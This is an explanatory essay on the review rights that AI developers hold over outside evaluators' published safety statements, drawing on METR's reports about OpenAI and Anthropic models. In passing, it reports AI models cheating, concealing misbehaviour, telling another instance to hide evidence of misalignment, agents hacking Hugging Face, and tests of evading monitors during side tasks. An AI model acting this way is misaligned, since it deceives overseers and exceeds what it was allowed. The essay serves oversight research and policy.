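# Disclosing what say AI developers have over outside evaluators' published statements

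## How a developer comes to have a say over an evaluator's statement

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build highly capable AI models, often let outside evaluators test those models or check the developers' claims about safety. The evaluator then publishes a statement about what it found. An evaluator may be a nonprofit such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) or SecureBio, a business such as the security firm Irregular, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Customers, legislators and journalists rely on these statements because they cannot do the work themselves. The model may not be on sale yet, and much of the evidence belongs to the developer. The developer often has a review right over the statement, meaning some power to see, comment on, cut, approve or stop it before publication.

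A developer gains a say over an evaluator's statement when the evaluator needs access that only the developer can give. An evaluator can test a publicly available model without the developer's permission and without having to show anyone a draft. METR's list of model evaluations, which accompanies its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, labels twelve of fifteen as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. To test an unreleased model or see a company's internal records, an evaluator has to ask the developer, which can set terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does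 the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### From first contact to publication

An engagement starts with the developer deciding which version of the model the evaluator gets, what information comes with it and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Some evaluators get more than 20 business days before release and some get none; Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and the UK institute had less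 than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These terms limit what the evaluator can later assert. After a few days of black-box testing, it can report that it did not find a dangerous capability, but it has much weaker grounds for writing that the capability is absent.

The evaluator next signs a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which it promises to keep what it learns secret. In the first pilots, this almost completely barred publication. METR has written that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Later agreements allow publication on certain conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one of them, an evaluator may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, the evaluator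 discloses no confidential information without permission, and it first submits the intended use to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing".

A developer's say over a statement depends largely on what the agreement treats as confidential. In OpenAI's excerpts, the term covers the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A transcript that the evaluator produced with a test it designed can therefore count as OpenAI's confidential information. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on its status at the proposed date of publication. Results on the final model may therefore fall outside that part of the definition once the model is released, while results on an earlier snapshot, or on a version without safeguards, remain covered. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

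The parties also settle the scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may answer. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the range of dates, the investigators had seven questions to answer, and OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for repair were out of scope. This form of influence is easy to overlook because no one has to cut statements about topics that were out of scope from the start. Evaluators can easily disclose it by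 stating the limits, as METR did in both cases.

Then the evaluator runs its tests or reads its documents. The developer can affect the results here too, sometimes for good reason. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. A poor set-up does understate what a model can do, but readers need to know about this advice because it affects the results before drafting begins. The evaluator's staff also keep quiet during this period. METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, even internally, and tells staff to use only public information when commenting on a developer. The formal statement is therefore likely to be all the public hears from the people who did the work.

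Developers commonly receive a private report, containing more than the public one, before anything is published. In METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, each company received a private report and then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A company could also withdraw without any announcement until it gave that approval. A private report warns the developer of bad news, but it can also improve the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they had raised questions about the data and its completeness, and it supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

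The last stage is the public draft. Depending on the contract, the developer may point out errors, ask for removals, comment on tone or withhold its consent. METR's notes on independence describe arrangements that range from a week's notice to a full veto. A developer's comments can influence a report even when it has no power to enforce them. After OpenAI gave feedback on the Hugging Face report that went beyond redactions, METR corrected mistakes and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR says it stands by the substantive conclusions.

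### Why developers ask to review

Evaluators generally accept that some review is fair. In its summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calls it "very reasonable" for a developer to check that a report reveals no sensitive intellectual property. Even details that look harmless can reveal it. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model's log-probabilities, the scores it assigns to possible next words, may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. They also note that an evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

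Some details would help a reader do harm. A biosecurity evaluator that published its most successful prompts would make them available to people who might misuse them, and UK AISI, the British institute, has noted the tension between being open about methods and keeping dangerous capabilities hard to reproduce. Evaluators share this concern. SecureBio withholds hazardous material, whatever the developer wants, after checking it against a reference set or consulting outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the views of the developers' industry association, warns that a detailed account of a safeguard could help an attacker get past it. Attackers may also target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

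Legal privilege protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers, but the company can lose that protection by disclosing them. This matters most when an evaluator investigates an incident that may end in court. A developer's files also contain confidential information about customers and suppliers. OpenAI's published clauses explicitly cover this information but do not mention privilege. If an evaluator assesses several companies at once, the assessment could expose one participant's secrets to another.

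Developers also get a say because an outsider with a few days on site will misread things. The Hugging Face investigators at first thought a label that recurred in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual mistakes, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company dispute the findings but keep unresolved disagreements visible in the record.

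Secrecy also serves the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes an evaluation as an exchange in which the model's owner and the evaluator each have information they want to keep from the other. SecureBio, for instance, keeps some test questions entirely to itself so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on those it has shared.

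These reasons support a limited power to remove a trade secret, a hazardous detail or a mistake. They don't support removing a conclusion because it is embarrassing, and SecureBio's policy denies developers any authority to do so. A contract can give a developer more power than these reasons support. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published requires written approval without listing any grounds for refusal.

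### Why an attestation makes the problem sharper

Readers of an ordinary technical paper can check the author's description of the results against the tasks, settings and scores, and disagree with it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality of the work and, where feasible, repeat it.

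An attestation is a signed public statement about results or evidence that readers cannot see in full. Many statements are part paper and part attestation, including METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures, explained the difference and called neither robust, so readers can judge the estimates themselves. But METR based its judgement that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. If such scores stay private, readers have to trust METR's account of what they show.

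Suppose an evaluator's draft reported "serious gaps" in a company's monitoring, but the published version reported "areas for improvement". If the published version were a paper with a table of missed attacks, readers could see that the softer phrase understated the problem. An attestation has no such table, so readers have only the phrase to go on, and the draft that would reveal the change is private. Brundage and colleagues make the related complaint that public information on AI systems rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld."

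Reviews of a developer's own documents are the clearest case. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to undermine the company's work or safeguards, so METR's verdict rests on passages that the public cannot read. Readers occasionally get a comparison. METR (2026), for example, later reviewed two successive versions of a similar Anthropic report and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

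### Who holds the pen

An evaluator's findings can be published in its own report, in a document by the developer, or in a joint text. The evaluator chooses the words in its own report, subject to any review right it has granted. SecureBio says it keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and write-up, and publishes alongside the company so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

When a developer publishes an outside evaluator's findings itself, it usually does so in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is one example. The developer decides which outside findings to include, how much room they get and what appears next to them. OpenAI has said that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice with OpenAI.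 The developer's account can also differ from the evaluator's. OpenAI stated in the card for gpt-oss that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own tally adds up to eight, and it counted one more, a request for clear criteria for calling a model highly capable, as only partly addressed. The difference is small, but someone who read only the card would not know that METR was still unsatisfied on that point.

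In a joint text, both sides have to agree on each sentence, so a reader cannot tell whose judgement a sentence expresses or what either side gave up. Whole assessments written this way are hard to find. The closest example is a few passages in the Hugging Face report, where METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe what OpenAI had removed. METR decided what the rest of that report said, subject to OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI's separate *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the outside investigation, but METR did not see it before publication.

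## The kinds of review right, from advance notice to veto

An evaluator that writes every word of its own report may still have promised the developer some power over the text, and these powers differ widely. The imagined draft that reported "serious gaps" in a company's monitoring can illustrate the differences. Suppose the phrase rests only on the finding that the monitoring system missed 30 of the 100 attacks the evaluator staged. The company dislikes both the phrase and the figure, and its review right determines what it can do about either.

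### What each right allows

The weakest right is to receive a courtesy draft, which the evaluator sends before publication only as notice. The company can prepare a public reply or argue to the evaluator that "serious" is unfair, but the evaluator decides whether to change the text. If it disagrees, the phrase and the figure both appear on the planned day. METR sent a draft of this kind for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies received the non-final draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR told them that it was not asking for approval. After reading their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information that week.

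Under a right of factual comment, the evaluator must also let the developer point out errors and must consider its reply, but the evaluator still decides what to change. If the company shows that ten of the 30 missed attacks took place while its engineers had the monitor switched off for repairs, the evaluator should correct the figure. The company could not insist on the phrase "areas for improvement", because it has no special knowledge of how bad a gap must be to count as serious. In practice, it is hard to separate factual corrections from objections to a judgement, since a company can present almost any such objection as missing context.

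Comments can also give the evaluator new evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it followed up on the arguments in the drafts and got further non-public evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Such exchanges can improve both parties' work, which is a good reason to allow comments even when the developer cannot enforce them.

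A redaction right on listed grounds lets the developer have specified information removed, but only for reasons named in the contract, such as trade secrets, hazardous details or customers' data. In the example, the company could remove the figure if the number and the description around it would help an attacker get past the monitor, but it would have no ground for removing "serious gaps". The list limits what the developer can remove only if the evaluator or a neutral third person has the final say on whether a ground applies. If the developer has the final say, it can remove whatever it is willing to call a trade secret.

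Under a consent requirement, the evaluator can't publish non-public information until the developer agrees to release it, and the developer doesn't have to give a reason. The developer can therefore keep a fact out by not replying, whereas a contract that lists grounds for objection lets the evaluator publish unless the developer objects on one of them. In the Frontier Risk Report, each company had to clear its own non-public information and could redact or anonymise any of it. Under those terms, the figure of 30 missed attacks might have been attributed to an unnamed company or left out, but the company could not have dictated what METR wrote instead.

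OpenAI had similarly broad power over the Hugging Face report. It could redact any non-public information except an outline of the engagement's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research had secured OpenAI's agreement to this exception at the outset. The exception is modest, but it guarantees that the public learns at least what the investigators set out to do and under what conditions.

An approval right, or veto, covers the whole text, including sentences that contain no secret. The company can block the report over the word "serious" without mentioning the figure. It cannot write the report itself, and an evaluator that won't soften the phrase can abandon publication, but then nobody reads any of the report. An evaluator that has spent weeks on the work therefore has a strong reason to accept "areas for improvement", and the company may get its change without refusing consent. OpenAI's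 published clause on written approval grants this kind of right.

An approval right also gives the developer power over timing. A company that takes three weeks to read a draft can keep a finding from the public until customers have adopted the model. Review can be quick. OpenAI had at most five days with a preliminary version of METR's report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR sent on 14 November 2025 and published on 19 November. But METR's published description of the terms set no deadline, and without one, an evaluator that needs approval has little recourse if the developer delays.

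A silent exit lets a developer leave an assessment before publication without the public learning that it took part. Companies in the Frontier Risk Report could do this for any reason until they approved the first piece of non-public information about themselves. Because the private reports came first, a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

A silent exit gives a company less control than a veto. The company can remove itself but can't change the wording, a report on several companies still includes the findings about the others, and the option eventually expires. But a company that blocks a report the public is expecting may have to explain itself, whereas a company that leaves silently has nothing to explain. The evaluator's own secrecy helps keep the exit unnoticed. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) has described, only the researchers directly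 involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. A silent exit therefore belongs at the top of the scale because of what it can hide, although approval is the strongest right for controlling wording.

Developers often hold several of these rights at once. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had a courtesy draft, a consent requirement and a silent exit, but no approval right. A reader told only that METR didn't need their approval would not have known about the consent requirement or the silent exit, both of which are stronger than a courtesy draft.

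### The right, the understanding and the exercise

A developer can hold a wide review right, agree informally to use it narrowly, and then hardly use it at all. The right is what the contract permits and the developer could enforce. The informal understanding is what both sides expect the developer to do with the right. The exercise is what the developer asked for and what the evaluator changed as a result. A statement such as "the company reviewed this report for confidentiality" does not distinguish between the three, because it could describe a contract that allows only confidentiality review, a promise to use a much wider power only for that purpose, or what happened on this occasion.

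METR's note on independence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max distinguishes OpenAI's right of review from how OpenAI used it, though mostly in a footnote. At the top of the report, METR says that it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". The footnote explains the understanding that OpenAI would check for confidentiality and intellectual property, but would not be approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR also says there that it made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, nor any other changes that it considered problematic.

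According to the same footnote, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For this reason, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

That right covered the main finding, METR's conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR had measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. Once the model was on sale, it could have made such a measurement through public access and published it without asking anyone, and outsiders could have checked it. But the low-risk conclusion also relied on the model's reasoning traces and on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified. These included assurances that no training had directly pushed the model to hide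 misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's core results. Confidential information from OpenAI also supported METR's assumption that time horizons would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. OpenAI could therefore have stopped METR from publishing its judgement of the risk, which was what most readers wanted.

The understanding gives readers limited assurance because the evaluator cannot enforce it. If OpenAI's lawyers had objected to a conclusion about risk, METR could have complained that this went beyond what the two sides had agreed, but it would still have lacked permission to publish. The people who share an informal understanding can also change jobs. The two sides describe it a little differently, since OpenAI's account of its reviews includes factual accuracy and METR's does not. It is also odd that the communications team helped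 approve the text if the review was only about secrets. That team may have been coordinating the timing of the release, but protecting a company's public image is a normal part of its job, and METR does not explain why the team was involved.

METR's statement about the exercise is more useful because it concerns something METR knows directly. But it leaves room for changes that METR considered unproblematic, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of what would count as a problem. The August 2025 report on GPT-5 had its own note on independence, and Lucas Sato of METR's technical staff later listed online what METR had redacted from it, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that the redactions didn't affect the conclusions or the tone. A list like that gives readers more definite information than an assurance that nothing important changed.

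Sato also defended the review itself as reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. Sato has a point, since an evaluator trying out methods with a company's cooperation does not owe the public what a statutory inspector would. But the evaluator doesn't control how people use its work. A journalist who reports that outside experts found a model low-risk is unlikely to mention that the experts said their work was not robust formal oversight.

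METR's June 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol is almost word for word the one it had published seven months earlier. As before, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, the informal understanding was the same, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. In one small change, METR now says it could freely publish whatever depended only on *information* that had become public, where the earlier note said *access*. The new word is broader, since a developer can publish a fact about a model without giving anyone access to it, but the change may just be editorial.

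The Sol evaluation is a better test of the understanding, because some of what METR published was unwelcome. METR wrote that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It based this partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR's footnote implies that OpenAI could have blocked the conclusions about risk that METR drew from those incidents, but OpenAI didn't. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding, though not strong evidence, because METR presented the findings as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could catch serious misalignment. Nobody outside the two organisations knows whether OpenAI would have blocked a draft that drew the opposite conclusion.

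The Hugging Face report shows most clearly why readers need to know how a developer used its review right as well as what the right was. OpenAI had to approve the texts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says this review left their tone unchanged. For the report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had only the narrower power to redact, yet METR edited the tone after OpenAI's feedback. METR may have thought all of those edits were improvements, and the report was far longer, with much more to get wrong. But someone who ranked the three reports by contract alone would apparently have misjudged where OpenAI had more influence over tone.

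### Approval went away and came back

METR's terms with developers have not moved steadily towards independence. The early pilots gave it no right to publish. By November 2025 it could publish a full report if OpenAI approved. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the companies had no right to approve the public text, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. In June, the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol again required developer approval.

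Most likely, the terms depend on the kind of work. The Frontier Risk Report covered four competing companies over a fixed period and was not tied to any model's release. If each company had held an approval right, each could have held up a report about the other three, and METR would have had to satisfy all four on every sentence. The Sol evaluation concerned one company's unreleased model and took place under what METR calls a standard nondisclosure agreement. METR had also worded its claim carefully in May, saying only that the companies could not approve "this industry-level publication", which did not rule out approval rights over other publications.

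The two reports share some evidence. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire that METR had used for the Frontier Risk Report. In May, METR could publish conclusions based on OpenAI's answers without OpenAI's approval of the text, though OpenAI had to clear any non-public details. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish conclusions based on the updated answers if those answers were still private. Because the subject matter overlapped and the parties were the same, the sensitivity of the information can't fully explain why only the June report needed approval.

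Readers cannot tell which right a developer had from whether a published review is favourable. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also committed to publishing another review if the final text contained changes that materially affected its opinion. METR evidently felt free to criticise the report and to return to the subject, but the same review could have appeared whether or not Anthropic held a veto, because a company with a veto can choose to let criticism through.

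Readers also can't tell from the label "partnership" who could change or stop the text. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* uses it for the 2023 pilots and for the evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5. Those include arrangements as different as a ban on disclosure and a report that needed sign-off.

METR now also keeps a page of principles for its work with AI companies, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing in each assessment any conflict that it could not mitigate. Outsiders can hold an evaluator to standing principles, but these do not replace a statement of the terms for each report. For example, OpenAI took part in both the May and the June publications but had different rights over the two texts.

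### When a redaction right works as a veto

When nearly all the evidence comes from the developer, a developer who can only remove information can still affect the evaluator's conclusion. The ranking of review rights from courtesy draft to veto is based on the assumption that removing information leaves the conclusion unchanged.

The Hugging Face investigation came close to this. OpenAI supplied the investigators' two main sources, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of some 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. If OpenAI had used its redaction right fully and removed everything that came from these sources, METR and Redwood could still have told the public that they had spent six days at OpenAI and had seven questions to answer, and they could have described the terms. But they could not have supported an answer to most of those questions, so OpenAI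 would not have needed a formal veto.

Such a power is a complete veto only if it covers the evaluator's conclusions as well as the information behind them. In the monitoring example, suppose the company removes the figure of 30 missed attacks under a right to redact anything non-public. The evaluator might still be free to write that it found serious gaps and cannot publish the evidence. Readers couldn't check this claim, but they would have the warning. If the contract also covers judgements drawn from confidential material, the company can remove the warning too. METR's footnotes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol describe this broader power, under which OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

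The word "depended" is open to interpretation, because evaluators usually mix public and private evidence. For example, METR based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on both the public long-term trend in AI capabilities and OpenAI's benchmark scores. A sensible test is whether the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion, with similar confidence, from the public evidence alone. METR's own time-horizon estimates for Sol were too unreliable to settle the matter, so the judgement probably did depend on the scores, in which case OpenAI could have blocked it.

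A developer therefore gains power over an evaluator's conclusions by sharing more evidence. An evaluator that tests only the public model can publish what it likes, but it knows less. Each confidential document it reads may make its conclusion better informed and also give the developer more control over that conclusion. Evaluators should still accept the documents in most cases, but they have good reason to settle what say the developer will have over their conclusions before they start reading, since they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

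Selective redaction can do more damage than a veto because it can mislead the public instead of just withholding information. For example, if a company removes the 30 attacks that its monitor missed and leaves the 70 that it caught, the report makes the monitor look better than it is. An evaluator with editorial control can respond by removing the 70 as well, stating that the remaining evidence gives a false picture, or refusing to publish. These responses work only if the contract allows them, and in particular only if the evaluator may say, without the developer's consent, that something important is missing.

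A redaction right is also weaker when the evaluator has evidence from other sources. The Frontier Risk Report used information from four companies, as well as tests of public models, system cards and other published work. If one company had withheld everything about itself, METR could probably still have defended its general conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments, but it could not have defended a finding about that company. A redaction right can therefore give each company an effective veto over what a report says about it alone, even if it doesn't threaten an industry-wide conclusion.

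So the name of a right can mislead, and its effect has to be worked out for each conclusion. One way is to delete everything the developer is entitled to remove from the draft and look at what remains. If the conclusion remains with enough of its evidence, the developer has only a power to redact. If the conclusion remains without support, readers have only the evaluator's word for it. If the developer can remove both the 30 missed attacks and the phrase "serious gaps", it has a veto over that finding, and the evaluator should disclose it as a veto even if the contract mentions only redaction.

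## Redactions and whether they matter to the conclusions

In most cases METR has published, the developer removed a few details and left the conclusion in place. Such cuts can still mislead readers, even if every remaining sentence is true.

Suppose the evaluator of the company's monitoring system drafted this passage: "The monitor missed 30 of the 100 attacks we staged, compared with 12 last year. We had three days and tried only simple attacks, so a determined attacker would probably do better. At the company's request, we do not describe the attacks." If the company removes the number, readers learn only that the monitor missed some attacks, which could mean two or sixty. Without the comparison, they don't learn that the monitor has got worse. Without the sentence about the three days, they take 30 per cent as the evaluator's best estimate, though the evaluator thinks the real figure is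 higher. Without the last sentence, they have no reason to suspect that the evaluator knows more than it wrote.

A redaction is material if it would change how an informed reader judges the conclusions, even if the conclusions themselves stay the same. For example, if a redaction removes a comparison showing a decline since last year, the evaluator could still write "serious gaps", but a reader who knew about the decline would worry more about next year. Removing the name of the firm that supplied the monitoring software would probably make no difference.

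It also matters whether readers can see that something is missing. Evaluators can mark each cut, for example with a black bar or a footnote that gives the reason, or they can remove text without leaving a trace. Sometimes they say in a general note that they removed material, without showing where. In a report on several unnamed companies, however, a marked gap in one paragraph could help readers work out which company it describes. That is a reason to leave out some marks, but evaluators can still disclose the cuts in a general note.

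### The cuts in METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR's review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, published in October 2025, contains the clearest disclosure of a material redaction. OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in the company's safety framework. One of METR's six urgent recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for that label. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the label seemed to depend heavily on the fourth. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

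METR's draft referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper on the tests and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so and disclosed the "one material edit" in a footnote, where it also said that it had not changed its conclusions or takeaways.

Both statements can be true. METR could still conclude from the published paper that OpenAI had only partly addressed the recommendation. But the comparison might have shown that OpenAI had dropped some criteria from the draft, which would make it look evasive, or that it had added an explanation after METR asked for one, which would make it look responsive. Readers can't tell from the footnote which is closer to the truth. OpenAI's stated reason is also broad enough to cover anything in a draft, however harmless. This is a particular problem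 for a review that was partly about how OpenAI responded to advice, because comparing the text before and after the advice provides some of the best evidence of that response.

Even so, readers can learn from the footnote who asked for the cut, what it concerned and why. They know that the two versions differed on a subject METR was still dissatisfied with, and they can ask OpenAI about it.

The list of cuts from the GPT-5 report, which Sato posted on LessWrong, an online forum, has three items:

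- further details and specific language from the "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August

The list gives the subject of each cut but not its content, so readers have to judge which cuts could have mattered. The longer extracts would have let outsiders check METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning against more examples. The context about the interim report might have shown what METR told OpenAI before it finished, or it might have been administrative.

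The checklist is the most likely of the three to matter. It is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm because METR can't test them itself, for example that the developer did not train the model to hide its intentions. The exact wording of an answer can matter. During METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic first indicated in its checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader who saw only a summary of the first answer could not have noticed how much depended on the word "negligible". Nothing suggests that a similar problem lay behind the GPT-5 redactions, but outsiders can't rule it out from Sato's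 list.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table that puts short summaries of OpenAI's assurances next to the assumptions they supported. METR says that OpenAI gave it more detail but that it considers the summaries accurate. For the 20-hour limit on future time horizons, however, the table notes only that OpenAI shared confidential information. Elsewhere, METR explains that its forecast had allowed for OpenAI having similarly capable models in-house 60 days before release. It chose that figure before OpenAI shared anything on the subject, and the confidential information later made it more sure of the figure. Readers can't check that information, but by METR's account it supported an assumption METR had already made.

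### METR's four tests

METR has also judged cuts that a developer made to its own document. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic asked METR, which had both the full and the redacted text, to comment publicly on the difference, and METR applied four tests to the redactions.

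The scope of the redactions is their general nature and extent. METR found them relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers need an outsider to confirm this because they cannot otherwise know whether the unmarked text is complete.

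Anthropic said publicly that it made redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. The redactions count as justified if METR agreed with those reasons, and METR agreed that everything Anthropic removed fell under one or the other. This finding is modest because much of what happens inside an AI company is commercially sensitive.

METR also asked whether the cuts reasonably balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, because a detail can be a real trade secret and still be so important to the public that the company ought to release it. METR thought they did, because publishing each detail would have helped transparency or safety only marginally, or would have done harm.

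The last test, materiality, was whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report. That wording is too narrow, since a redacted fact can also be the reason an evaluator agrees. In practice, METR looked for redactions that were material to its assessment as a whole, and it found some.

These redactions concerned how much more capable the newer models were than their predecessors. Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Claude Opus 4 (the computing power needed to reach the same performance with unchanged training methods) and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. This information helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, and METR says it relied on redacted information in agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the information. The final report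 says that METR received the estimate and the details but leaves out both, and METR thought it right to keep them secret.

A redaction can be justified and still matter to the conclusions, so readers need to know both whether it was justified and whether it matters. If METR had said only that the redactions were justified, readers might have assumed that the missing passages were unimportant. Readers would also want to know that METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute.

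The tests covered only text that Anthropic had cut from its report, but METR also relied on other private evidence. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR did disclose one uncomfortable detail from the answers, that training had to a limited extent put pressure on the models to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

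### Why the number of issues fell

METR's own review also changed before publication. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR called an issue minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, and significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a particular claim but did not overturn that conclusion.

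METR dropped half its criticisms, but not necessarily under pressure. It says in its appendix that Anthropic addressed many of the points from its first review. For example, Anthropic revised its report's discussion of pressure on the chain of thought after METR asked questions. But METR doesn't say there how many issues it dropped because Anthropic changed its text and how many because METR changed its mind after a discussion.

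Readers can't work this out from the totals either. Some of the 12 published issues were not in the earlier version, so more than 11 of the original 23 must be missing from the published version. METR also says Anthropic addressed some issues that METR had raised in conversation or other messages, and the counts may never have included those.

When someone objects to an argument, it matters whether Anthropic repairs it or an employee explains in private why it was sound all along. Readers can judge whether a repaired argument is better, but they can't check a private explanation because they see neither the objection nor the answer.

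METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, handles this much better. Its appendix reproduces the issues that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one that had already been resolved in private correspondence before Anthropic added the missing information to the report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could plausibly produce them too. Readers can use the revised report to judge whether METR was right to drop this objection.

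METR also labelled the issues it had withdrawn because of private explanations that Anthropic did not put in its report. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, but it withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers can see that METR asked and was satisfied with the answer, though they still don't know the cause.

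Private information did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR about flaws in its own experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published scores suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. It published both reactions.

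### When nothing has been redacted

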